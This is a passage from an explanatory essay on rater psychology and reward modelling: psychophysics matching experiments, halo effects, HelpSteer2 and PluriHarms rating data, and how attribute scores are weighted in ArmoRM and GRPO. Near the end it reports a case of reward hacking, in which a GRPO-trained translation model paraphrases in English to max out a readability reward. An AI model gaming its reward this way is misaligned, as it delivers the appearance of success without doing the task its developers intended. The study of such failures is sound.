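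We can't tell from those scores whether the patterns looked different in the two sets or whether people only reported them differently. In the second experiment, 80 new judges therefore judged the difference or the ratio in darkness between two patterns at a time. Both groups put the pairs in nearly the same order. If the set had changed how dark the patterns looked, judges who saw the mostly light set should have found the step from 12 to 18 dots larger than the step from 60 to 90, and judges who saw the mostly dark set should have found it smaller. Mellers and Birnbaum also used these judgments to estimate how dark each pattern looked, and the estimates were almost identical in the two sets.

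In the third experiment, 157 judges compared the darkness of a dot pattern with the size of a circle. They rated how much the circle's size exceeded the pattern's darkness on a scale from −90 to 90, where 0 meant the two were equal. They also rated the "total intensity" of the pair. Everyone saw the same six circles, but each of four groups saw a different set of dot patterns. Two sets were the mostly light and mostly dark ones, and the other two had wider ranges, the widest from 6 to 180 dots.

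This time, the scale values depended on which other patterns were in the set. A pattern of 27 dots was judged darker relative to the same circles when most of the other patterns were light. The scale distance between the 12-dot and 90-dot patterns was also larger in sets where those were the lightest and darkest patterns than in the set that ranged from 6 to 180 dots.

Mellers and Birnbaum assumed that the circles had the same values in all four groups, so any effect of the dots on how large the circles seemed would have been included in the values for the dots. They also assumed that people report sums and differences in a regular way. Comparing the two tasks helps test whether the results reflect only a habit of giving high numbers. Such a habit would raise both ratings, whereas a pattern that really counts as darker should raise the total and reduce the circle's lead over the dots. A model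 in which each pattern had the same value in both tasks left only 4.4% of the variation in average judgments unexplained, compared with 3.1% for a model with separate values, so a reporting habit alone is unlikely to explain the results.

The shifts went in the direction range-frequency theory predicts, but the curves bent less than predicted. Heller says existing results are reputed to fall about halfway between the predictions of the two camps, and these results seem to as well.

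Mellers also used the method on judgments closer to ratings of AI outputs. In another experiment from 1982, which she and Birnbaum summarize, people judged how fairly a university department paid its imaginary staff, given each person's merit and salary. They considered a salary fair when it had the same place among the salaries as the person's merit had among the merits. Merit has no physical measure, and it is quite different from pay, so the judges had to compare unlike things, much as a rater does with harm and help. This is evidence that relative standing matters in judgments that aren't sensory, although fairness may be a special case, because many people think the best performer should get the best pay.

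### How far the results fit together

The two kinds of experiment are consistent with each other. People can match intensities across senses in an orderly and fairly consistent way while the task and the set of stimuli stay the same. Their matches change when the set changes, or when the stimulus they had been adjusting becomes the standard. Defenders of a shared scale can attribute this to shifting reference points, while defenders of standings can argue that the matches only ever reflected those reference points.

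One result from 1982 is a problem for the simplified version of the reference theory. If people judge darkness by its distance from a reference on a shared scale, moving the reference shifts every pattern's judged darkness by the same amount, so the difference between 12 and 90 dots should stay the same. That difference shrank when the range grew, so the unit changed as well as the starting point. A defender of the theory would have to say that the set of patterns stretches the scale itself, and a scale that stretches differently for each sense, depending on what else people have seen, is a weak basis for comparing scores.

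The range of outputs in a batch can therefore distort more than the levels of harm and help ratings. If a batch contains one appalling output, the differences in harm among the remaining outputs may all count for less against the same differences in help. A developer could not safely rely on unit comparability alone, even without comparing levels, if two raters worked on batches with different ranges.

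If the second experiment generalizes, developers may get more consistent ratings by asking raters to compare two outputs for harm alone than by asking them to score one output at a time. People who compare dark patterns with each other seem to be judging something that the set of patterns doesn't affect. It is less clear whether the sensory results indicate how large any of these effects would be for text, because loudness and brightness belong to separate objects and have similar ranges and exponents, while harm and help are often properties of the same sentence.

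### A test on AI outputs

The experiments above used noises, lights, dots, circles and imaginary salaries. A comparable test on AI outputs would need graded sets of outputs, matching in both directions, and a mix of items that the experimenter varies.

The graded sets replace the volume knob. One set could contain 20 pieces of household advice that range from harmless to likely to put someone in hospital, all of similar length and none of much use. The other could contain 20 harmless pieces that range from useless to excellent. Using a separate set for each attribute prevents a rater's view of a text's harm from affecting her view of its helpfulness. A first group of raters would order each set by comparing pairs on its one attribute, since this kind of judgment stayed steady in 1982.

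A second group of raters would then match outputs across the two sets. Some would start with a harmful output and pick the one from the other set that is as helpful as the first is harmful. Others would start with a helpful output and pick a harmful one. The difference between their matches measures how much it matters which kind of output raters start with. To hide which output is being matched to which, the experimenter can instead show one output from each set and let a computer choose each new pair after the rater answers. The experimenter would ask half the raters whether the first output is more harmful than the second is helpful, and ask the other half the reverse.

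The most important step is to vary the mix of harmful outputs between groups of raters. All raters see the same helpful outputs and six shared harmful ones, but the other harmful outputs are mostly mild for one group and mostly severe for another. The earlier example with two batches of six, where the same output stood at 0.65 in the mild batch and 0.35 in the severe one, suggests how large a difference to expect. If the helpful outputs are evenly spread, a rater who goes by standings should match that harmful output to a helpful one about two thirds of the way up the helpful set in the group with mostly mild outputs, and about one third of the way up in the group with mostly severe ones. Another group could see the same outputs plus one that is far worse than all the others.

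| Change | One scale, fixed references | One scale, references that depend on role | Standings within each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters pick the harmful output instead of the helpful one | Matches stay the same | Matches shift | Matches stay the same |
| Most of the other harmful outputs are severe | Matches stay the same | Matches stay the same, unless the references also follow the mix | Shared harmful outputs match less helpful ones |
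| One far worse output joins the set | Matches stay the same | Matches stay the same, unless the scale stretches | A step in harm matches a smaller step in help |

In each mix, the experimenter should also have some raters compare harmful outputs with one another. If those comparisons also change, the mix has altered how people read the texts, and a shift in the matches would no longer be evidence for standings. Mellers and Birnbaum detected their effects with about 40 judges per group, so the test would cost little compared with collecting an ordinary set of ratings.

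A test of commutativity would be harder to build. Raters would have to find an output twice as helpful as another is harmful, and then one three times as harmful as that is helpful. With only 20 outputs to choose from, doubling first and tripling first might lead to the same output simply because there are no others in between. Raters would also remember their choices. A person can set the same noise 15 times without remembering her earlier settings, but she will recognize the piece of advice about bleach she picked last time and pick it again. The experimenter could avoid this by having many raters follow each route once, but would then lose the individual results. In a group average, raters who fail in opposite directions would cancel out, and the group would appear to pass.

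In either test, raters might answer a different question from the one they were asked. Someone asked whether one output is more harmful than another is helpful may instead consider whether she would accept the harm to get the help. To check for this, the experimenter could ask another group that second question about the same pairs. If harm and help balance at the same levels in both groups, the matches probably reflect what harm and help are worth to the raters, and are little evidence of how intense either one seems.

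## Whether ratings of AI outputs measure separate qualities

The test proposed above uses one set of outputs for harm and another for help, so that a rater's view of one attribute can't affect her score for the other. But on an ordinary rating form, someone who scores the same output on five attributes may form a single opinion of it and base all five scores on that. Comparing a point of correctness with a point of coherence would then not be a comparison of two separate qualities, because both scores would reflect the same opinion.

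A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression, or one salient attribute, affects the rater's scores on other attributes. Edward Thorndike gave the first evidence in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He found that army officers' ratings of their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character had correlations that were too high and too even. (A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.) For three of the officers, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike concluded that even capable judges struggle to judge a person's qualities separately.

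Fluent prose is the most likely source of a halo effect in ratings of AI outputs. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn that people tend to believe text that is easy to read. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 relied on rating scales to judge factual correctness and completeness. They recommend splitting an output into individual facts and checking each one.

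### Separating the outputs' correlation from the rater's

A correlation between two attributes doesn't prove that there is a halo, since accurate outputs may really be clearer. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to find out, the multitrait-multimethod table. A researcher measures at least two attributes by at least two methods, which can simply be two raters, and compares all the correlations. Suppose two people each score a hundred outputs for accuracy and clarity:

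| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy from one rater, accuracy from the other | 0.70 |
| Accuracy and clarity from the same rater | 0.60 |
| Accuracy from one rater, clarity from the other | 0.20 |

One rater's accuracy scores barely predict the other rater's clarity scores, with a correlation of only 0.20. That correlation would be higher if accurate outputs were much clearer, so most of the 0.60 correlation between a single rater's accuracy and clarity scores comes from the raters. The 0.20 is a little too low, because the two raters' scores correlate at only 0.70 even when they rate the same attribute. Dividing 0.20 by 0.70 gives an estimate of about 0.29 for the correlation between accuracy and clarity in the outputs themselves.

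Campbell and Fiske also wanted scores for the same attribute from different methods to agree more closely than scores for different attributes from the same method. Here the first level of agreement is 0.70 and the second is 0.60, so accuracy and clarity narrowly pass.

Changing the rater removes only the errors that differ between raters. If confident prose misleads both raters, the ratings will still be correlated, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the correlation to the outputs. To catch an error the raters share, she needs a different kind of method, such as looking up the facts.

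### Agreement and correlation in HelpSteer2

The published figures for HelpSteer2 allow a rough version of this comparison. Wang and colleagues report how well raters agreed on each attribute and how closely each attribute followed helpfulness. Their agreement statistic, a weighted kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it behaves much like a correlation. Three people rated each output, and an average of three ratings is steadier than one. If two raters agree at r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the averages of two separate trios would agree at

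$$\frac{3r}{1+2r}$$

The table gives this estimate next to each attribute's correlation with helpfulness. The last column comes from an earlier collection, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe in *HelpSteer*.

| Attribute | Agreement, two raters | Agreement, two trios (estimate) | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, first HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
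| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Complexity and verbosity easily pass Campbell and Fiske's test, and coherence passes too. Correctness fails because a trio's correctness scores followed its own helpfulness scores slightly more closely than they would probably have followed another trio's correctness scores. These results assume that the published correlations use each trio's average. If they use single ratings, the figures are 0.94 for helpfulness and 0.79 for another rater's correctness scores, so correctness fails by more and coherence narrowly fails as well.

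NVIDIA's data cleaning also suggests that ratings of helpfulness and correctness overlap. As a last step, Wang and colleagues dropped about 10% of the outputs because raters' helpfulness scores for them, or for the other output to the same prompt, differed by more than 2 points. Agreement about helpfulness naturally rose, by 0.085. Agreement about correctness rose almost as much, by 0.078, while agreement about complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01. Raters who disagreed about how helpful an output was evidently also disagreed about how correct it was.

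All of these figures overstate how much raters agreed, because up to five people rated each output and NVIDIA kept the three who agreed most. It discarded about half of all ratings in the process. In the initial collection, agreement was 0.47 for helpfulness and only 0.17 for coherence. Agreement on coherence is also low because the scores vary little. When nearly every output deserves a 4, a few stray 3s make up most of the variation, so raters who rarely differ by more than a point can still get a low kappa.

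None of this shows that the raters did a bad job. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so some overlap with the other ratings is to be expected. And three raters who miss a false claim will overrate both correctness and helpfulness, even without a halo effect.

In the first HelpSteer dataset, ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together accounted for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. Correctness alone accounted for 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness, 0.8525), so the other three added about a third of a percentage point. Coherence had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, but correctness already accounted for nearly all the variation that coherence could predict.

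### When a correlation near 1 empties the question

Suppose correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of exactly 1. Every correctness score c would then follow from the helpfulness score h by one formula, with b positive:

$$c = a + b\,h$$

A developer who adds the two scores with positive weights gets

$$w_h h + w_c c = (w_h + b\,w_c)\,h + w_c\,a$$

This ranks all outputs by helpfulness whatever the weights are. No output scores higher than another on one attribute and lower on the other, so nobody has to decide how much of one attribute is worth giving up for the other. Whether an output counts as "more correct than helpful" depends only on a and b, which come from the wording of the form. The three views may differ on this pair of attributes, but their differences don't change any decision about an output.

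When ratings of helpfulness and another attribute have a correlation of 0.94, the question of how to compare them hardly matters. If a developer rescales both sets of ratings to the same spread, adds them with equal weight, and then triples the weight on helpfulness, the new totals have a correlation of 0.996 with the old ones. For helpfulness and verbosity, the same change gives a correlation of 0.90.

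The exceptions can still matter. In one example in the guidelines, the user asks for a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments. "No" scores 4 for both correctness and helpfulness. A full sentence with the same content also scores 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, because the user asked for one word.

The correlation between two attributes also depends on which outputs are rated. In HelpSteer2, whose outputs came from newer models, coherence predicted helpfulness less well than before. Wang and colleagues think this is because almost all the outputs were coherent. Helpfulness and harmlessness are related very differently from helpfulness and correctness. HelpSteer2 records safety only as a pass or a fail, but Bai and colleagues' reward models did worse than chance on one quality after training on the other, which suggests that helpfulness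 and harmlessness often conflict. Whether ratings can be compared remains a question for that pair.

### Confident outputs and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked for both problems, halos and errors that raters share, in ratings of the chatbots of the time. In one experiment, crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten types of error. The researchers included some outputs that the model had written for a different prompt. These outputs were irrelevant but no less factually accurate, and the researchers had told the crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request.

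The crowdworkers correctly marked the planted outputs as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. They did not report more repetition, bad formatting or refusals. Those faults are easy to see, whereas checking a fact takes work, so the halo effect seems to have influenced ratings of the attributes that people were most tempted to guess.

The form also influenced the overall scores. These scores were more closely related to almost every type of error when people had just checked a list of errors than when they had seen no list.

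In the second experiment, Hosking and his coauthors varied how assertive the outputs were by giving the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. They gave other instructions to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 outputs for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of these. The table gives the percentage of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals.

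| Instruction to the model | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers did under all three instructions. The gap was largest for confident outputs, where crowdworkers reported errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate, compared with more than half for cautious outputs. They also ranked the three kinds of output in reverse order of accuracy, judging the confident outputs the most accurate when the researchers had found them the least accurate.

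The reversal is less certain than the underreporting. The 300 outputs were spread over five instructions, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on 60 outputs or fewer, and the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. Hosking and colleagues also note that the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, and they don't present their own checks as unbiased.

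One group of raters scored overall quality and another scored assertiveness, and the two sets of scores still had a correlation of 0.68. This could mean either that assertive outputs are better or that they impress everybody. A multitrait-multimethod table that used different raters as its methods could not have distinguished between these explanations. Only the fact-checking, which is a different kind of method, showed that people were trusting tone.

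The halo effect is a problem for the view that raters use one scale of intensity, because it offers another explanation for orderly matching. A rater who matches an output's clarity to its accuracy in an orderly way may be matching her general impression to itself. The experiment is just as much a problem for the trade-off view. Someone who prefers a confident output with a mistake in it hasn't noticed the mistake, so an exchange rate between confidence and accuracy inferred from her choice would be wrong.

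### Harm ratings from a hundred people

Even if raters can tell harm from help, a harm score is hard to compare with anything unless it is fairly consistent. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The prompts were things users might type, not AI outputs. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts, and gave raters a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of a 0 and a question about trafficking children across borders as an example of a 100.

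People rated the same prompts differently even with the same anchors, which fits the earlier evidence that anchoring a scale doesn't make people use its middle in the same way. They disagreed most about moderately to fairly harmful prompts, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. Prompt content explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact.

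Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and this was among the strongest effects of any trait. The finding counts against the view that raters compare only standings. If people judge harm against everything they remember, those who have seen the worst of the internet should find a borderline prompt relatively mild. The finding doesn't settle the question, because people who are quick to see harm may also report more toxicity, and being a target of abuse is different from reading a lot of it. Still, anyone who holds this view has to explain the finding.

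### The same person, asked again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at whether individual raters are consistent. They argue that raters often have no settled preference and give an answer because they are asked for one. Some of their evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's chats with AI models in late 2023 and their ratings of the outputs. One person saw the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

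The PluriHarms ratings include three pairs of prompts that mean the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings of a pair were more than 30 points apart. For example, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing the automatic shutdown.

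The raters' inconsistencies shifted the average harm rating, whereas random errors would mostly have cancelled out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful.

In their abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 13 points as the shift in average ratings after filtering, but in their results they describe them as the gap between the two halves. Removing one of two equal halves moves the overall average by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points. That shift could still reverse a comparison between ratings. If an item averaged 48 for harm and 50 for help, filtering only the harm raters would make it clearly more harmful than helpful.

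The consistent raters aren't necessarily more accurate. If someone rates every dangerous prompt close to 100, her ratings can't vary much, so strict raters may look consistent just because their ratings are near the top of the scale. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommender systems in which people repeated extreme ratings more reliably than moderate ones. In another study they cite, 65% of users changed their rating when they re-rated an item after a short interval. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

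These results don't favour any of the three views. A steady perception of intensity can't easily explain why rewording shifts the ratings, and neither can standings, since every rater judged the same 150 prompts. A rater whose harm scores change by 30 points with the wording would probably also give unstable answers about how much help makes up for the harm.

### What people say matters and what they reward

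Raters can name separate attributes. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later collection in the same series, raters explained their choices in a sentence or two. About 49% of the explanations contained a word associated with correctness, 50% one associated with coherence and 31% one associated with verbosity. But a keyword count doesn't measure how much each attribute influenced the choice, and people don't always know that themselves.

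In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (October 2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they cared about with what they rewarded in their ratings. Participants first rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity. Helpfulness and factuality scored highest, at about 90 and 89 out of 100. Participants then sent prompts to up to four models at once and rated each output from 1 to 100, for a total of 29,347 outputs.

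Length had the strongest link with the ratings, although the survey didn't ask about it. An output that was longer than the alternatives by one standard deviation, a typical amount, scored 5.6 points higher when other measured features were equal. The corresponding figure was 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt and almost zero for cautious phrasing, even though participants had rated the importance of safety at about 80. Participants also perceived longer outputs as more factual, while the density of names and numbers made hardly any difference to that perception. This resembles the earlier result about assertive outputs, where people also judged a quality that is hard to check by a feature that is easy to see.

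Whether people's priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. When they used counts and formulas, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, they found no reliable match on average. They then took scores for how safe, creative or factual each model seemed from half of the participants, and compared these with the priorities and ratings of the other half. People who put more weight on an attribute favoured models that others perceived as strong on it. The effect was small, a little under 1 point for a standard deviation of each, but it disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute.

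This is the best evidence here that people tell the attributes apart. A halo effect within one rater can't explain it, because the perceptions came from different people. But across the 21 models, the perceived attributes had an average correlation of 0.92 with one another. The halo effect may explain some of that correlation, and some probably arises because good models are good at most things. After the researchers removed the quality that the attributes shared, the match between priorities and ratings fell to about 0.3 points.

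The study also gives the trade-off view some support. As in the laboratory work on importance weights, people's general statements about what matters were a poor guide to how they traded one quality against another. Their specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter outputs in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more.

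Nobody could measure well how much of one quality an individual would trade for another. Chen and colleagues found that people differed stably in how much weight they gave length, but across all features, estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations had an average correlation of only about 0.02. Most participants had about six conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights well. Using information about the individual improved predictions of which output that person would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all participants together improved them by 1.11 points.

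### Order, neighbours and choices

Laboratory judgments shift with the items around them, and some rating projects rely on this. In the first HelpSteer, people scored each output independently. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had raters score two outputs for the same prompt in a row, because their early analysis suggested that this gave better calibrated scores. They reasoned that if one output is much better than the other, its helpfulness score should be much higher. This probably does make the difference between two helpfulness scores more trustworthy. But it also makes a helpfulness score depend partly on the neighbouring output, which fits the standings view, and nothing in the procedure ties that score to a harm score.

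Order can also affect ratings. Elangovan and colleagues warn that what a rater reads first may anchor her later judgments, and recommend shuffling outputs so that one model isn't always first. PRISM shuffled its questions about priorities, so Chen and colleagues could check whether the order of those questions affected the answers. An attribute's position in the list changed its stated importance by at most 1.4 points, and the overall effect was not significant.

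A rater's scores may also conflict with her choices. Ghafouri and colleagues point to an experiment on gambles by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971). Many people chose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the large one. The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to the prize money when they name a price, and to the odds when they choose. This is a problem for the trade-off view, because the same person then trades prize money against the odds of winning at two different rates, depending on whether she is pricing or choosing.

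Such reversals seem uncommon in ratings of AI outputs, since the preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference closely followed the raters' own helpfulness scores. But the raters had just written those scores, and most people would hesitate to contradict themselves a minute later. A stricter test would collect the scores and the choices weeks apart, using pairs in which one output is safer and the other more useful.

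## How attribute scores are combined into one reward

Even when raters judge each attribute independently, the developer has several scores per output, and most training methods can maximize only one number. Developers therefore usually combine the scores in a weighted sum. Any such sum assumes something about how the attributes compare, and a wrong assumption may or may not do much harm in training.

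### What each rule requires

Write h for an output's helpfulness score and s for its harmlessness score, with higher scores better on both. A developer who adds them with positive weights ranks output A above output B exactly when

$$w_h\,(h_A-h_B) > w_s\,(s_B-s_A)$$

When one output's reward is subtracted from another's, a constant added to all the scores for one attribute cancels out, but multiplying those scores changes how much that attribute counts relative to the other. A weighted sum therefore requires a common unit, or weights that convert one unit into the other.

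Suppose the developer instead judges each output by its lower score, and A's lower score is for harmlessness while B's is for helpfulness. A then wins exactly when s_A is greater than h_B, which compares levels across attributes. This rule doesn't need units. If both attributes are rated on the same set of grades, any numbers that keep those grades in order give the same ranking.

A weighted product raises each score to a power and multiplies the results. With positive powers p and q, A wins exactly when

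$$\left(\frac{h_A}{h_B}\right)^{p} > \left(\frac{s_B}{s_A}\right)^{q}$$

If the reward is helpfulness to the power p times harmlessness to the power q, multiplying every helpfulness score by 3 doesn't change the ratio between two outputs' rewards, so the attributes don't need common units or levels. But the scores must be positive and on a ratio scale, because adding a constant to them would change the ratios. Nobody has shown that an output with a 4 for helpfulness is twice as helpful as one with a 2. The powers also set an exchange rate between the attributes, in percentages instead of points. If p is 2 and q is 1, a 1% gain in helpfulness makes up for a loss of about 2% in harmlessness.

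### Weights chosen on a benchmark

Wang and colleagues published the weights they used with HelpSteer2. They combined three of their reward model's five predicted scores into what they called a goodness score:

$$0.65\times\text{helpfulness} + 0.8\times\text{correctness} + 0.45\times\text{coherence}$$

Raters gave the output that blames eczema on a tainted soul scores of 1, 0 and 3 on these attributes, so its goodness is 0.65 + 0 + 1.35, or 2.0. Coherence accounts for two thirds of that total. A list of ordinary treatments, with scores of 3, 3 and 4, gets 6.15. In one training run, Wang and colleagues had a model write ten outputs for each of 20,000 prompts, then trained it to prefer the output with the highest goodness to the one with the lowest.

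They found the weights by searching for the combination that did best on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a better output and a worse one, and a reward model passes a task if it gives the better output the higher score. For the test, they added weights of 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. Their larger reward model had weights of 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. Its weight for helpfulness was probably 0.3, but the list contains a misprint.

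The two models then scored 88.8% and 92.0% on the same benchmark that was used to choose their weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), who propose another way to choose weights in *ENCORE*, warn that such a search risks leaking information about the test into the model. The leak is probably small because there are only five weights to adjust.

The trade-off view recommends inferring weights from choices, but these choices reflect what RewardBench covers. One of its categories counts a refusal as the better output for an unsafe request, and another tests maths and code. A company that makes a homework helper might choose quite differently. Some of the implied exchange rates are also odd. For the smaller model, one extra point of complexity more than makes up for a lost point of coherence (0.55 against 0.45). Few people would accept that trade. Complex language may simply accompany something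 else that the benchmark favours, such as expert knowledge.

The training run with goodness scores raised the assistant's score on MT Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, from 8.04 to 8.09. The results don't show whether the weights helped or hurt, because Wang and colleagues' table includes no assistant trained with different weights.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

With a fixed weight, a point of safety counts the same in a question about algebra as in one about poisons. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024, not the HelpSteer2 team) describe ArmoRM, a reward model that sets new weights for every prompt. They wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt could easily provoke an unsafe output, and helpfulness to count more in maths.

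The researchers began by merging eight collections of ratings, which cover 19 attributes. People rated some of the attributes and GPT-4 rated others. The collections used different scales, so the researchers rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1. One step on a five-point scale became 0.25, while the step from "unsafe" to "safe" became 1. They kept similar attributes separate, such as helpfulness in two collections, because different judges had rated them by different rules. ArmoRM then learned to predict all 19 scores for any output.

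Scores on most attributes rose with verbosity, so a sum with positive weights would have rewarded length. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity score from each other attribute's score. They chose the multiple that left no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, the collection that GPT-4 scored.

Finally, a small network takes the prompt as input and gives each attribute a weight. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1. The researchers trained this network on roughly a million pairs of outputs, adjusting the weights until the Bradley–Terry formula predicted the recorded choices as well as possible.

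Learning the weights from choices largely solves the problem of units. If the safety scale had been half as long, the network could have doubled the weight on safety relative to the rest. The scales' zero points don't matter either, because two outputs for the same prompt get the same weights, so adding a constant to one attribute changes both totals equally. How much ArmoRM trades one attribute against another therefore comes from choices between whole outputs, as in conjoint measurement.

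However, many of those choices came from GPT-4's ratings, not from people. UltraFeedback, which contains these ratings, supplied 340,000 pairs, more than any other collection. Developers turn the ratings into choices by picking the output with the higher overall score, or the one with the higher average of GPT-4's four other scores. In the second case, a network that learns weights from the choices partly recovers the equal weights used to make them.

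ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model it was built on. Its weights may not explain the whole gain, because ArmoRM also learned from more data. Li, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of weights more directly, using a reward model that scores outputs on ten safety rules. On RewardBench's safety tasks, it was 85.5% accurate with equal weights and 86.0% with weights from a network like ArmoRM's. But all ten rules concerned safety, and weights probably matter more when attributes conflict. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give no examples of the weights ArmoRM learned, so readers can't check whether safety actually counts for more in a question about poisons.

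### Stated weights and effective weights

An attribute's influence on a total also depends on how much its scores vary. If every output gets a 4 for coherence, coherence can't affect the ranking whatever its weight. An attribute's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores, a measure of their typical distance from the average.

Suppose a developer adds two uncorrelated scores with equal weights, and their standard deviations are 1.2 and 0.3. The effective weights are then 4 to 1. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is the sum of the two variances:

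$$1.2^2 + 0.3^2 = 1.44 + 0.09 = 1.53$$

The attribute with the wider spread contributes 16 times as much variance as the other, or 94% of the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that when scores are uncorrelated, each score's correlation with the total is its own standard deviation divided by the total's. In the example, the correlation is 0.97 for the attribute with the wider spread and 0.24 for the other.

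HelpSteer2's weights look different after this adjustment. The table shows the spreads of the raters' scores, but the reward model's predictions may vary less.

| Attribute | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Coherence has 24% of the stated weight but only 14% of the effective weight. Even 14% overstates its influence, because helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 and almost always raise or lower the reward together. They act like a single score with an effective weight of about 1.8, six times that of coherence.

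A small effective weight is a mistake only if the stated weights are wrong. Swing weighting gives an attribute less weight when the options hardly differ on it, and outputs in HelpSteer2 hardly differ in coherence. If a point of coherence really is worth 0.45 and a point of correctness 0.8, coherence should have little influence on the ranking.

Developers who don't trust the stated weights often standardise the scores by subtracting each attribute's average and dividing by its standard deviation. All attributes then have the same spread, so equal weights give them equal influence. But the developer has assumed that one standard deviation of harmlessness is worth one standard deviation of helpfulness. Raters never said so, and the assumption means something different in each batch because the standard deviations differ.

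Suppose helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1.2 in two batches of outputs, while harmlessness has a standard deviation of 0.3 in the first batch and 1.2 in the second. After standardising within each batch, a point of harmlessness counts as much as 4 points of helpfulness in the first batch but only 1 point in the second. The relative weight of harmlessness falls by three quarters because the second batch contains more dangerous outputs.

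### Giving every reward the same spread

Recent work on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, standardises rewards within even smaller sets. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, the model writes several outputs for one prompt. The developer adds up each output's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Training then makes outputs with above-average totals more likely and those with below-average totals less likely. Because GRPO standardises only the total, a reward that varies widely between outputs can dominate that total.

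Ichihara and colleagues showed how badly this can go. They trained models to translate English into Japanese with two automatic rewards, one for accuracy and one for using easy Japanese. The readability reward had the wider spread. They then asked another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare the translations with those from before training. These are the results for a small Llama model:

| | Accuracy | Readability | Judge prefers it to the untrained model |
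|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

In one case, the model trained with GRPO paraphrased the English sentence in English instead of translating it into Japanese. The readability formula gave this output 0.99 because it contained no difficult Japanese words. MO-GRPO, the researchers' own method, standardises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. In all five pairings of a model with a target language, MO-GRPO beat the untrained model more often than GRPO did.

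This is the clearest evidence that adding scores carelessly does harm. But it shows only that GRPO's accidental weights were bad, and equal spreads may not give the right ones either. A developer who cared about accuracy could also have raised its weight by hand. The judge's verdicts also don't always match the rewards. For one model, MO-GRPO left accuracy at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred the new translations 88.8% of the time.

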